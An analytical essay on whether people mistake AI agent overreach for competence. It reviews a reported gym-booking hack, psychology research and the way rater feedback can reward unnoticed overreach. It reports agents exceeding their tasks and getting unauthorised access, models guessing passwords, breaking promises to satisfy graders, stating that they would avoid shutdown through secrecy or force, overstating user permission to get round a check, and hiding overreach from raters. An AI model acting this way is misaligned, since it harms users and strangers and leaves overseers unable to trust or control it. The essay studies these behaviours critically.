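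Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) used the gym case to illustrate a "dystopian hazard", then praised the same persistence for helping Claude make a major advance on a 167-year-old mathematical problem after 650 failed ideas. Someone could admire that persistence and still object to what the agent did at the gym, because all 650 attempts were part of the task and none harmed a stranger.

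### Doubts about the gym story

Many readers questioned whether the hack had happened. Bird's employer sells AI products to other businesses, and Information Age reports that the most upvoted commenter in a Reddit thread about the case took his claims "with a huge grain of salt". One of Schneier's readers made the same objection. Another noticed that ABC's article described the bookings as both weeks and months ahead, and questioned why Bird was alarmed, since he had asked to be moved up.

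Tidy (2026) followed up the story for the BBC in *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class*. SigmaLive's reprint of his report adds that the incident happened in April, almost four months before ABC's article, and that Bird had since deleted his blog post without explaining why and declined to be interviewed. Readers who found an archived copy thought an AI had drafted it. This doesn't show that Bird made the story up, because people delete posts that attract unwelcome attention, and an AI can help to write an accurate account. But neither Anthropic, whose model the agent used, nor the maker of the booking software had answered Engadget's request for comment.

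The number of reports adds little support, because they all seem to rely on Bird. Men's Fitness' *AI assistant hacked Australian gym* retells ABC's account, and ASD (2026), a notice from Australia's cyber-security agency, repeats it as an example of the risks of agents. AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* lists the hack as having "reportedly" happened, while PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* states it as fact.

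PBS also leaves out Bird's request to move up the list, as does the summary in the joking post on X. In these versions, he only asks for a class and the agent removes a stranger on its own initiative, which is more serious overreach than Bird described. Anyone who laughed at the summary or was alarmed by the PBS report was reacting to that version.

Some sceptics suspected marketing. The Engadget writer thought AI companies would much rather read about powerful agents going too far than about debt and overspending, because the agent stories suggest "the technology works". Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio made a similar point to Information Age about recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their agents had hacked other companies during tests. He accepted that the disclosures were responsible, but thought they had also served as "highly effective hype marketing".

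This suspicion assumes that overreach will impress the audience, which is the hypothesis in another form. Neither man offered evidence that investors or customers react this way. The sceptics were not impressed, though many doubted the agent's abilities as much as its safety. Someone who thinks the hack never happened has not judged whether it was clever or dangerous.

### Why posts can't be counted like votes

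Sorting thousands of posts about Henry and the gym into admiring and alarmed would show how common each reaction was among the posts, but this can differ greatly from how common it was among the people who heard the story.

Suppose that 1,000 people read about the gym, and that 800 are uneasy and 200 amused. If one in ten of the amused readers posts a joke, but only one in a hundred of the uneasy readers posts a concern, there will be 20 jokes and 8 expressions of concern. About 71% of the posts would be jokes, although only 20% of the readers were amused. If uneasy readers were more likely to post, the posts would overstate unease instead. Nobody knows the real posting rates for these stories, so nobody can correct for this bias, and a larger sample would have the same problem. The thousands of Reddit complaints in Mittal and colleagues' study have this limitation too.

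Other people then decide which posts get seen. OpenClaw picks its testimonials, Reddit's users vote comments up, and journalists choose replies that are funny or quotable. The four replies to Finn that NDTV quoted may have been typical, or the liveliest of hundreds. A count of posts also includes some people more than once. On OpenClaw's page, one testimonial appears twice, and a user called orange_boy has three.

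Headlines are also limited evidence of how people reacted, because editors choose how to present a story. Bloomberg used the word "rogue" for an agent that sent too many messages, and NDTV used it for one whose owner was showing it off. The word may have alarmed readers more than the events alone would have, or readers may have clicked because they expected to be entertained.

These sources can still disprove sweeping claims. Bird and Bhatia are counterexamples to the idea that a capable agent keeps its user from noticing overreach, and hey_zilla's post counts against the idea that everyone is alarmed by an agent that edits its own instructions. But nearly all the people whose backgrounds we know work in technology or write about it, so even these examples are weak evidence about non-experts.

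A pollster could learn much more by showing the gym story to a random sample of adults and asking how clever and how dangerous they thought the agent was. Half could read the version in which Bird asks to move up the list, and half the version without that request. Comparing the two groups' answers would show how much people's reactions depend on the request, which several retellings left out.

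## Why might overreach look like competence?

A few of OpenClaw's users seem to mistake overreach for skill, and the way people judge each other and their machines may explain why. Psychologists have studied how people decide who is clever, what makes software seem capable, and how observers react to someone who breaks a rule. None of their experiments showed participants an AI agent that went beyond its task, so they are only indirect evidence about the parent and her school sale, and some are very indirect.

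### Good plans and good results

When people call someone intelligent, they may be judging how well the person planned or how well things turned out. Kryven (2018), in *Attributed Intelligence*, separated the two with short animations of a mouse searching a maze for a treat. The treat could be behind any dark square, so a mouse that took a silly route could, by luck, find it sooner than one that searched sensibly. Viewers rated each mouse's intelligence from 1 to 5.

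In one experiment, 30 people recruited online watched 40 clips of a mouse searching for a treat, about half of which stopped before the mouse found it. Going by their explanations, 19 people judged the mice by how efficiently they searched and 11 by the result. Those who judged by result rated an efficient, lucky mouse about 1.5 points higher than an efficient, unlucky one, while those who judged by efficiency rated the two about the same. In a later experiment, 94 people watched replays of real people's searches, and 55 judged by efficiency, 33 by result, and six gave mixed answers.

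These 94 people had first searched similar mazes themselves. Of the 52 who said they had thought their moves through, 41 judged other people's searches by efficiency. Of the 34 who said they had guessed, 21 judged by outcome. Kryven concludes that people who find planning hard tend to judge by outcome. Kryven, Ullman and colleagues similarly found in *Plans or Outcomes* (2021) that people rely on outcomes when they lack context or mental resources. The parent may well lack context, since she can see that the gym is full but may not know whether the agent's steps were a good way to fill it.

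If she judges by results, she will rate the plan that raises the most money as the cleverest, and the office password will make no difference. If all three plans raise the same amount, she should find them equally clever.

If she judges by efficiency, her rating depends on which downsides she counts. The only downside to a route in Kryven's mazes was the number of steps the mouse took, and no maze had a door it was forbidden to open. Borrowing the password is an efficient way to reach every family if she counts only time and effort, but it is a poor plan if she also counts the trouble it could cause with the school. The wider plan might even look less intelligent than the modest one, since writing to forty businesses is a lot of work for a sale with a £200 budget. People who judge by efficiency therefore have no general reason to prefer the plan that does more.

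Results can also affect how people see an agent's character, even when the agent didn't cause them. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reanalysed two experiments in which a simulated robot scouted dangerous buildings and advised people whether to put on protective gear. The robot's assessments followed a fixed script, so people who worked with the same version got different results only because of their own decisions to follow or ignore its advice.

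People who made more correct decisions rated the robot as more benevolent, even after the researchers adjusted for the robot's version and how often people took its advice. Each extra correct decision went with a rating about 0.13 points higher on a seven-point scale in the first experiment (199 people) and 0.10 points higher in the second (159 people).

The evidence that results affected ratings of the robot's ability was much weaker. Only 78 people in the first experiment answered all those questions, and in the second, taking people's decisions into account did not clearly improve the predictions. If the same bias applies to AI agents, a successful sale might do more to make the agent look well-meaning than to make it look skilled. Andrew Bird's comment that the bot behind the gym hack was helpful and not malicious partly fits this pattern.

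The data are also only correlational. Gurney and colleagues suspect that people who did well were in a better mood and so rated the robot more highly, but they can't confirm it. People who paid closer attention may have both made better decisions and had more reason to appreciate the robot.

### Acting without being asked

Overreach involves taking the initiative, and software seems to look more capable simply because it takes the initiative. In *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023) start from a theory that people judge each other mainly on *warmth* (how friendly and trustworthy someone seems) and *competence* (how capable and confident they seem). Across nine studies with 3,300 participants, they found that people judge AI systems in the same terms and mostly see them as more competent than warm.

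In one experiment with 903 people, some read about an AI system that could act without being prompted, and others read about one that waited for a person to prompt it. The first group rated their system as more autonomous (3.42 against 2.80 out of 5), and people who saw more autonomy also tended to see more competence.

In one study, 1,040 people played a game with an AI system for small amounts of money. Each player had ten tokens and chose how many to give away, and each token given was worth five to the other player. In some games the AI took its turn by itself, and in others it waited for the person to click a button. People rated its competence at 3.68 on average when it acted by itself and 3.36 when it waited, although the button had nothing to do with how well it played.

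This experiment is probably the best support for the hypothesis, because the AI looked more competent when it acted unprompted, even though it was no more skilled. The hypothesis predicts that the parent would rate the wider and acquisitive plans as more competent than the modest one. But the effect was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in ratings. The AI was also only taking its turn in a game, as everyone expected it to, which is very different from opening a payment account that nobody asked for.

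In the first round, people gave more tokens to an AI they saw as warm, but its perceived competence made no measurable difference. By the second round, perceived competence was also linked to giving, though less strongly than warmth. Ratings of warmth depended largely on whether the AI's rewards matched the player's, averaging 3.08 when they matched closely and 2.26 when they didn't. If people grant permissions the way they gave tokens, the parent's answer to the request for administrator rights would depend more on whether she thinks the agent shares her aims than on how competent she thinks it is.

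### Assuming that the agent has its reasons

People also expect AI to reason through its decisions. In *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), 100 people rated how either a typical person or an AI makes decisions, on a scale from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason). The average rating was 4.33 for a person and 8.35 for an AI.

This belief could make overreach look well considered. If a human volunteer searched old emails and used the office's password, the parent might think he was nosy or careless. If an agent did the same, she might assume it had worked out that this was the best way to reach the families. She would then be more tolerant of an agent than of a volunteer, especially with the acquisitive plan, because that plan needs the most explaining.

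The same paper tested whether the belief affects what people do. In a game with 626 people, another player proposed how to split a dollar, and the participant could accept or leave both with nothing. Everyone got an offer of ten cents, but half were told it came from an AI. Of those, 49.2% accepted, compared with 37.5% of those who thought it came from a person.

The researchers think people saw the AI as rational and responded rationally themselves, since ten cents is better than nothing. But they asked people for their opinion of the other player only after the decision, so some may have adjusted their opinion to fit the decision. People may also have felt less need to punish a machine for being unfair, in which case they would tolerate more unfairness from an AI without admiring it. Carro and Lagnado's readers, who blamed an AI less than a person for choosing the same hack, may have felt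 something similar.

People's belief that an AI is rational also seems to weaken when it does something unpleasant. In a separate survey, 101 people rated an AI's reliance on reason 5.8 points higher, on average, than its reliance on feeling. Among people who had just received the ten-cent offer from an AI, the gap was 1.3 points. The questions were worded differently, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But if the parent disliked what the agent did with the password, she might also stop assuming that it had a good reason.

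### From clever to caring

Someone who thinks an agent is clever might also assume that it means well. Many safety researchers reject this inference because they hold the *orthogonality thesis*, the view that an agent can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. On this view, an agent's intelligence doesn't indicate whether its goals are good.

Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine studies with 3,895 participants and found in every study that people expected a more intelligent AI to be more moral. Participants read about an AI, or in some studies a man called Tom, whose intelligence was either high or low, or suddenly increased a lot. All nine studies were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data.

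Expecting a more intelligent AI to be more moral could be sensible if "moral" only means knowing right from wrong. In the last three studies, the researchers therefore asked people separately about *moral competence*, such as understanding norms and predicting harm, and *moral motivation*, such as wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. They also told people to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are. In one of these studies, a big increase in the AI's intelligence raised its moral competence rating by about 2.5 points on a seven-point scale and its moral motivation rating by about 1.8. Tom's moral motivation rating rose by only about 0.8. People apparently thought that an AI that got better at achieving its goals would also care more about others.

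Myers and Everett measured trust with one question about how trustworthy the AI would be, and safety with one about how dangerous it would be.

| Study | What people compared or judged | Trust in a more intelligent AI | Danger from a more intelligent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | Optimistic and pessimistic forecasts of AI's intelligence | Higher | Higher |
| Pilot B | An AI with high or low intelligence | Higher | Unclear |
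| Pilot C | A language model before and after an upgrade | Unclear | Higher |
| Pilot D | An autonomous agent before and after an upgrade | Unclear | Higher |
| Study 1a | An AI with high or low intelligence | Higher | No effect |
| Study 1b | An AI before and after an upgrade | Higher | No clear fall |
| Study 2a | An AI that was good or bad at achieving goals | Higher | No effect |
| Study 2b | An AI before and after it got better at achieving goals | Higher | Slightly lower |
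| Study 3 | What an upgrade would change | Expected to rise | Expected to rise |

*Results for AI only, from Myers and Everett. "Unclear" marks results that different parts of the paper describe differently.*

The paper reports both a rise and a fall in danger for Pilot B. In one part, it links the rise in trust in Pilots C and D to an upgrade in the AI's morality, but in another it reports that greater intelligence raised trust in every study.

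Intelligence raised trust much more reliably than it lowered perceived danger. In Study 2b, the intelligence upgrade raised trust in the AI by about 2 points and lowered perceived danger by about 0.4, but the evidence for the drop in perceived danger was weak. In Study 3, people expected the same upgrade to make the AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

Myers and Everett suggest that people think a more intelligent AI could do more harm but would be less inclined to. Consistent with this explanation, people in Study 3 who expected a bigger rise in moral motivation tended to expect a smaller rise in danger, though the link was only just statistically significant. Admiration might therefore reduce people's worry without removing it.

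It is also debatable whether people are wrong to link intelligence and morality. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable models today tend to match human moral judgements more closely, which they attribute largely to safety training. Someone who trusts a capable model may therefore be roughly right, but "for the wrong reasons", and could be badly wrong about a capable model without this training.

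In the school sale, the cleverer the agent's plan looked to the parent, the more she would credit the agent with good intentions. If she then found out about the password, she might assume that the agent meant no harm. But people also infer intelligence from morality. In Study 1b, making the AI more moral raised its intelligence rating by about a point, roughly as much as making it more intelligent raised its morality rating. Myers and Everett also cite a finding by Stellar and Willer (2018) that people judge those who act immorally as less competent, even while saying that morality shouldn't matter to job performance. If the parent thinks it was wrong to use the password, she may therefore see the agent as less clever.

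The mostly British participants in these studies read that an AI was highly intelligent but never saw it do anything, so the results don't show what people would infer from watching an agent do good work while breaking a rule.

### Breaking rules and sounding sure

*Breaking the rules to rise to power* (van Kleef, Homan and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies in which people who broke a norm looked more powerful to others. The violations included taking coffee from someone else's can, ignoring bookkeeping rules and dropping cigarette ash on the floor. The researchers think this happens because rule-breakers seem free to do as they like.

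*Prosocial norm violations fuel power affordance* (2012) reports three experiments in which people gave more power to someone who broke a rule to help others, for example by closing a window when this was forbidden. The agent in the acquisitive plan does something similar when it uses a password to help the sale, and it then asks for administrator rights. If people treat agents the same way, the helpful breach would make the parent more willing to grant the request.

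But an agent can look powerful without looking competent. Safety researchers worry about the power an agent would gain from the acquisitive plan, because of instrumental convergence, so a parent who found the agent powerful might be more alarmed by it. A person who ignores a rule also shows that he can risk the consequences, whereas an agent has no job or reputation to lose. People may just think it is faulty, as Chris Boyd did when his agent sent more than 500 messages.

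Among people, too, rule-breakers don't always gain from breaking rules. *When and how norm violators gain influence*, a review of this research, also describes how others keep them in check through anger and other negative emotions, gossip, exclusion and formal punishment. *Effects of Rule Behavior on Dominance, Prestige, and Leadership Granting*, by Homan, Wanders and colleagues, distinguishes breaking a rule from bending it, which means infringing it without technically breaking it. A lot of overreach by agents may look more like bending. The parent gave the agent access to her whole mailbox and never told it not to use any passwords it found there, so she may not think it broke a rule.

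People can also mistake confidence for ability. In *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence* (2012), Anderson, Brion and colleagues found that people who overestimated their own abilities seemed more competent to others and gained status in their groups as a result. An agent that opens a payment account and announces that it is ready may sound surer of itself than one that asks first. But an agent can also present a modest plan with complete confidence. Participants in He and colleagues' experiment trusted flawed but neatly laid out plans that didn't go beyond the task. Confidence could therefore explain why people trust polished work in general, but not why they would prefer the plan that does more.

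### When a benefit makes a risk look smaller

The *affect heuristic* is the tendency to judge something's risks and benefits by how good or bad it feels overall. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues named it in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). People who learned that a technology such as nuclear power was more useful tended to see it as less risky, although they had learned nothing new about the risk. Information about risks also tended to change how people saw the benefits. People who had to answer quickly linked high benefit with low risk more strongly.

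Of all the explanations, this one fits the hypothesis most closely. It predicts that the parent would see less danger in the borrowed password after hearing that the sale made a lot of money, even though the amount made is no evidence of how safe the password was to use. It predicts the same for the modest and wider plans, but those carry less risk to begin with, so there is less for the parent to overlook because of a good feeling.

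The heuristic can also work against an agent. Someone who dislikes the idea of an agent acting alone should see such an agent as both more dangerous and less useful. Many people in the FCA survey expected the version that acts alone to make more mistakes and do less to improve their decisions, which fits this pattern. Myers and Everett's Study 3 fits less well, because people expected greater intelligence to make an AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous. They were judging an imaginary AI, though, and might have felt more strongly about one that had just filled their school gym.

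### When approval makes sense

People may also approve overreach because it is worth the risk. As a rough rule, allowing an action makes sense when its benefit is greater than the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm.

Suppose asking local businesses for raffle prizes would bring in £60 worth, with a 5% chance of a mix-up that costs £100 to sort out. The expected cost is £5, so the parent should be glad the agent thought of it. Now suppose using the office password would add £80 to the takings, with a 1% chance of a data breach that costs £20,000. The expected cost is £200, so she should refuse.

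But most of that £20,000 would fall on the school. If her own share were £500, her expected cost would be only £5, and allowing it would be in her own interest. She wouldn't need to be impressed by the agent or mistaken about the danger. The numbers are invented, but they show why people could have sensible reasons to treat some kinds of overreach differently from others, as Yan's participants did when they approved an unrequested call to the airport far more often than a public post.

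A parent who cares about the school might still approve the use of the password because she doesn't know how likely a breach is or how much harm it would do. The agent might say only that it wants to "invite all families", without mentioning whose password it would use. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved far fewer forbidden actions when they saw an on-screen explanation of what each one would do, which suggests that many approvals came from missing facts rather than admiration.

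Safety researchers and the parent are also answering different questions. The researchers want to know what they can infer from the borrowed password about how this agent, or a more capable one, would behave elsewhere. The parent is deciding about one sale, so she could share all their worries about AI in general and still think the risk to her sale is small. That reasoning is weaker if she lets the agent keep running afterwards, because its behaviour this time is evidence of what it will do with her accounts next time.

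### Telling bias from good judgement

People could reasonably worry less about a skilful agent than a clumsy one, because a skilful agent probably has fewer accidents. But skill is weaker evidence that an agent will keep to its task. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, how often agents completed tasks was unrelated to how often they overreached. An experiment should therefore ask people to estimate separately how likely the school sale agent is to make a mistake and how likely it is to do something else that nobody asked for. A skilful performance could reasonably lower the first estimate. If it lowered the second just as much, that would suggest bias but not prove it, because safety training may make some capable models better behaved too.

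Gurney and colleagues point out that people who see better results could reasonably rate an agent more highly if the agent caused them. A fair test therefore has to keep the agent's behaviour the same and let luck change the results. Everyone could read the same acquisitive plan, with the password step pointed out. Half would learn that the sale raised £900 on a sunny day, and half that it raised £300 because a storm kept families at home. Because the weather is no evidence about the agent, the sunny-day group's judgement would be biased if they thought the agent less likely to misuse a password in future than the storm group did.

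Researchers could test for the affect heuristic by varying how much people stand to gain. Some would read that using the password should bring in an extra £50, and others £500. More people could reasonably allow it for £500, but they would have no reason to think a data breach less likely, because the password and the mailing list are the same in both versions. The study would need to ask people how likely they think a breach is as well as whether they approve, since someone who accepts the risk and someone who underestimates it because the gain is larger would both approve.

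## Do user feedback and demand reward overreach?

If the parent likes how the school sale went, she may give the agent a thumbs up and use it again next year. Both decisions can affect later agents, because companies train AI systems on people's ratings and build what customers will pay for. Overreach could spread this way even if nobody admires it, as long as people like the results and don't see or don't mind how the agent got them.

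### From ratings to a trained agent

To train an agent on human feedback, a company first has people compare pairs of responses to the same request and choose the better one. It uses their choices to train a *reward model*, a separate AI model that scores any response. It then trains the agent to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

A standard formula connects the scores to people's choices. If response A scores rA and response B scores rB, the chance that a person prefers A is:

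P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The chance is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A is one point ahead, and 88% if A is two points ahead. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match people's choices as closely as possible.

Each choice records which response someone preferred, but not why or how strongly. If three people slightly prefer the response in which the agent filled the gym for a sale, and two are appalled that it used a password to do so, the reward model learns only that 60% of them preferred that response.

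### How many raters need to notice?

Suppose raters compare two agents' work on the sale. One agent followed the modest plan, and the other used the office password to reach every family. Raters who don't notice the use of the password prefer the fuller result 75% of the time, and those who notice always reject it. If 20% notice, raters choose the fuller result in 80% × 75% = 60% of comparisons. Solving the formula for the difference in reward gives that result an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, although nobody in the example approves of using the password.

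Overreach wins fewer than half of the comparisons once more than a third of raters notice it. How much these ratings change the agent depends on the last step of training, where companies usually penalise it for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The weight of this penalty is often written β. In the simplest mathematical version, training multiplies the odds of overreach by exp(reward advantage / β), so a smaller β lets the ratings change the agent more.

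| Raters who notice | Comparisons overreach wins | Reward advantage | Overreach after light training | Overreach after heavy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 1.10 | 25% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 60% | 0.41 | 14% | 87% |
| 33.3% | 50% | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 45% | −0.20 | 8% | 1.5% |
| 60% | 30% | −0.85 | 5% | under 0.1% |

*Invented example in which the agent overreaches in 10% of runs before training. Light training uses β = 1 and heavy training β = 0.1.*

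With heavy training, raising the share of raters who notice overreach from 20% to 40% cuts its final rate from 87% to 1.5%. The actual drop would probably be smaller, because real training stops short of the mathematical ideal and real reward models make mistakes. Even so, training can turn the preference of a modest majority of raters into a strong habit in the agent.

The one-third threshold also depends on the invented numbers. If raters who miss the password prefer the fuller result 90% of the time, 44% of raters would have to notice it before overreach lost. If they prefer it only 60% of the time, 17% would be enough. Some people who notice may also accept the step, as Yan's participants often did. If those who notice still choose the fuller result 30% of the time, 56% would have to notice.

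Existing studies give only a rough idea of how many users would reject overreach. About 28% of Zhang, Guo and Li's participants rejected the leaky message over privacy, and Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 39% of the hidden coding defects. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers in which a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary permission request partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% rejected it.

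Some of these figures are above one third and others are below it, and none comes from raters comparing an agent that overreached with one that didn't. Anthropic's testers were working in a test environment, with nothing of their own at risk. But their attention faded during a session. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which may matter for people who rate responses all day.

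Training could also make overreach harder to notice. Suppose 80% of raters notice the password when the agent mentions it in its summary, and 20% notice when it doesn't. An agent that mentions it would win 15% of comparisons against the modest plan, and one that leaves it out would win 60%. Ratings would then favour overreach only when the agent hides it. A company therefore can't assume that its agents are overreaching less just because they admit to less of it.

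### When raters think the agent is skilled

The raters in the example rewarded overreach because they missed it, but raters might also reward a risky step because they think the agent can take it safely. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road well away from it. A rater who assumes the car will drive perfectly should prefer the cliff road. If training then produces a car that drives imperfectly, it may go over the edge.

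In a human study, changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. In simulations, training on the preferences of raters who assumed a perfect agent often gave worse results than training on those of raters with more realistic beliefs.

This is closer to the hypothesis, because the rater's opinion of the agent's competence makes the risky choice look acceptable. Someone impressed by the flyer and the rota might worry less about the payment account because they expect the agent to handle the money well. But the experiments concern an agent's ability, not its authority, and even an agent that would handle the money well needs permission to do so.

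### What human feedback has favoured

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) used AI to write many test questions about models' stated views and wishes. They found some of the traits that worry safety researchers. Larger models expressed more desire to acquire resources and preserve their goals, and models trained more on human feedback expressed more desire to avoid being shut down. Because the finding about resources compared models of different sizes, it doesn't show that human raters rewarded a wish for resources.

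A better test is to examine reward models directly. At Anthropic, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) did this in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, giving reward models about 1,000 questions on each of nine traits, including desire for power, survival and self-replication. Most of the questions came from Perez and colleagues. Each had a harmless answer and at least one risky answer, and the researchers counted how often a reward model scored the harmless one higher.

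Reward models trained on human feedback were worse at penalising talk of power and survival than one trained on the judgements of an AI that followed written principles about these traits. This was true whether people had rated responses only for helpfulness or for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Human feedback therefore didn't reliably teach the reward models to penalise such talk. This doesn't mean that it taught them to prefer it, since a reward model that chose the harmless answer 60% of the time would still do worse than one that chose it 90% of the time.

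Kundu and colleagues also asked a chatbot trained only on feedback about helpfulness how it would protect something essential to its survival. It answered that it would keep the thing secret, mislead others and use force if necessary. The question was one of 65 they had picked because the chatbot repeatedly answered them badly, so the reply isn't typical. They stress that such statements don't show that a model wants anything. The reply also doesn't show that the chatbot would take a password while organising a school sale.

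The same paper suggests that companies can train these statements away fairly easily. Kundu and colleagues had an AI judge responses by broad principles, such as which response a person who deeply loves humanity would prefer. Chatbots trained on these judgements expressed much less interest in power, wealth and survival. One also became evasive when its training left out helpfulness ratings. Human raters marked it down for this, partly because the researchers had told them to penalise evasive answers even when both answers were harmless. Raters' scores therefore depend on their instructions as well as their tastes, and a company could just as easily tell them to check an agent's steps for overreach.

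The best-known case of user feedback causing trouble is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 after users complained that the model agreed with and praised almost anything they told it, a fault known as *sycophancy*. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Early tests had looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

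This shows that people can reward, in quick ratings, a trait that many of them dislike once they see more of it. The same could happen with overreach if a user rates the finished sale on Saturday and learns about the password the following month. However, flattery is in the text users read, and they noticed it within days. Overreach often happens in steps they never open, so they might complain much later or not at all.

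### When a program does the grading

Companies train agents partly on human ratings, but much of the training now uses automated graders, such as programs that check whether code passes tests. These graders don't give higher scores for a confident tone or a neat layout, but they can miss overreach if they check only whether the agent finished the task.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, its report on testing the two models before release, describes a case very similar to that of the school office's password. Some simulated computer tasks used in training accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details, and related cheating then appeared in tasks outside the training. Anthropic checked every task of this kind and removed the faulty ones from future training.

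This is strong evidence that training can reward resource acquisition by mistake, and that the habit can spread beyond the tasks where agents learned it. It doesn't show that people admire overreach, because the reward came from a flaw in the tasks. If anything, it weakens the case for blaming the public, since agents could learn to take passwords even if every human rater objected.

Models may also learn to aim for whatever a grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run, which focused on ability and included no safety training. They made two versions of each copy by training them on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One version's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders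 who prefer honesty. The other version's documents swapped these preferences.

The models then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. A copy from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if they said it rewarded honesty. An earlier copy broke it 40% and 24% of the time. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, which suggests that further training made the model much more responsive to what it expected the grader to reward.

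The two sets of preferences need to conflict, because a model told only that graders like something might reasonably infer that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular group, and the method correctly identified that group. But they studied coding tasks graded by a program rather than a person, and the copies of o3 they studied lacked the finished model's safety training.

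If the finding extends to agents that people use at home, what graders miss matters more. A model that tries to do what its developer intends has a reason to leave the office password alone even when nobody is checking, while one that tries to satisfy a grader has that reason only if it expects the grader to care. Both would behave the same in any test where the grader catches use of the password, so good test results wouldn't show which kind of model the company had built.

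### Training that reduces overreach

There is also evidence that training doesn't steadily push models towards power-seeking. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* gave one small version of OLMo-3 the same 76 scenarios at each stage of its training. An AI judge decided whether each answer showed signs of instrumental convergence, such as the model avoiding shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted behaviour.

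| Stage of training | Answers showing such signs |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% |
| Early in training with an automatic checker | 46.1% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

*Results for the 7-billion-parameter model, from Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR.*

The rise in the second row is only weak evidence for the worry about human ratings. That stage does learn from comparisons, but the developers' report on Olmo 3 describes building the pairs mainly from the answers of a stronger and a weaker AI model. The rise could also be due to chance. Eighteen scenarios began to show the signs and eight stopped, and a split at least that uneven would happen by luck about one time in 13.

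The final fall is better supported, and the rate also fell in a larger version of the model, from 35.5% to 22.4%. The peak of 46.1% is the least certain figure because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at that point, compared with 88% for the final model.

The last stage of training rewarded correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. Acquiring money or avoiding shutdown doesn't help a model solve an equation. In Anthropic's faulty computer tasks, however, guessing a password helped the model succeed. Automated grading may therefore discourage power-seeking in some tasks and teach it in others, depending on whether overreach improves the score. The OLMo-3 study measured only what the model wrote about imaginary scenarios, not what it did with real tools.

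Companies have a commercial reason to train against overreach, because customers complain when an agent deletes their work. Mittal and colleagues found thousands of such complaints. Anthropic's recent reports suggest that it is responding to the problem, though it doesn't say how much of the effort comes from complaints. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that the failure rate on a test of whether models take destructive actions in live systems fell from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 took fewer risks on its own initiative than Sonnet 4.6.

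Progress has been uneven. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and the model's internal activity suggested that it recognised these actions as transgressive while taking them. Mythos 5.1 ignores explicit limits less often than earlier models, according to Anthropic, but it accepts unverifiable claims of permission more readily than Opus 5 does. It has also got round a broken permission check by overstating what the user had authorised. Such incidents made up less than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored and occurred as the model tried to finish the user's task.

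Anthropic also investigated four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. It blamed recklessness in pursuit of the task and reasoning biased towards treating the real internet as a simulation. It found no single cause in the models' training. The biased reasoning did not become more common as reinforcement learning went on, and more training on good behaviour reduced it. So these incidents don't show that rewards led the models to overreach, but existing training did fail to prevent it.

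All these figures come from a company assessing its own products. They also mostly cover destroyed data, ignored limits and break-ins, which most customers would object to. A company could greatly reduce these problems and still train its agents to open useful accounts that nobody asked for, because few customers would complain.

### What users do with the controls

Demand for AI agents is growing quickly. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, average 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of projects on the software site GitHub that show signs of coding agent use has more than doubled since late 2025. Within about three months of its first release, OpenClaw received more than 100,000 GitHub stars, which developers use to bookmark software they like.

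None of this shows that people want overreach. Someone can choose OpenClaw because it works through WhatsApp and put up with the risk that it will spam their contacts. People can also give a project a star without ever installing the software. Permission settings are more informative because they show how much freedom people give an agent they are using.

The Decoder reports that in an Anthropic study from February 2026, new users of Claude Code let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. The share rose to more than 40% after about 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, particularly when something looks unusual, though The Decoder describes the increase as small.

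Experienced users may therefore be changing how they supervise the agent rather than giving up on supervision. Watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong can be more sensible than approving hundreds of harmless commands. This works only for problems that users can see in time. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the agent long before their 750th session, which would leave them out of the experienced group.

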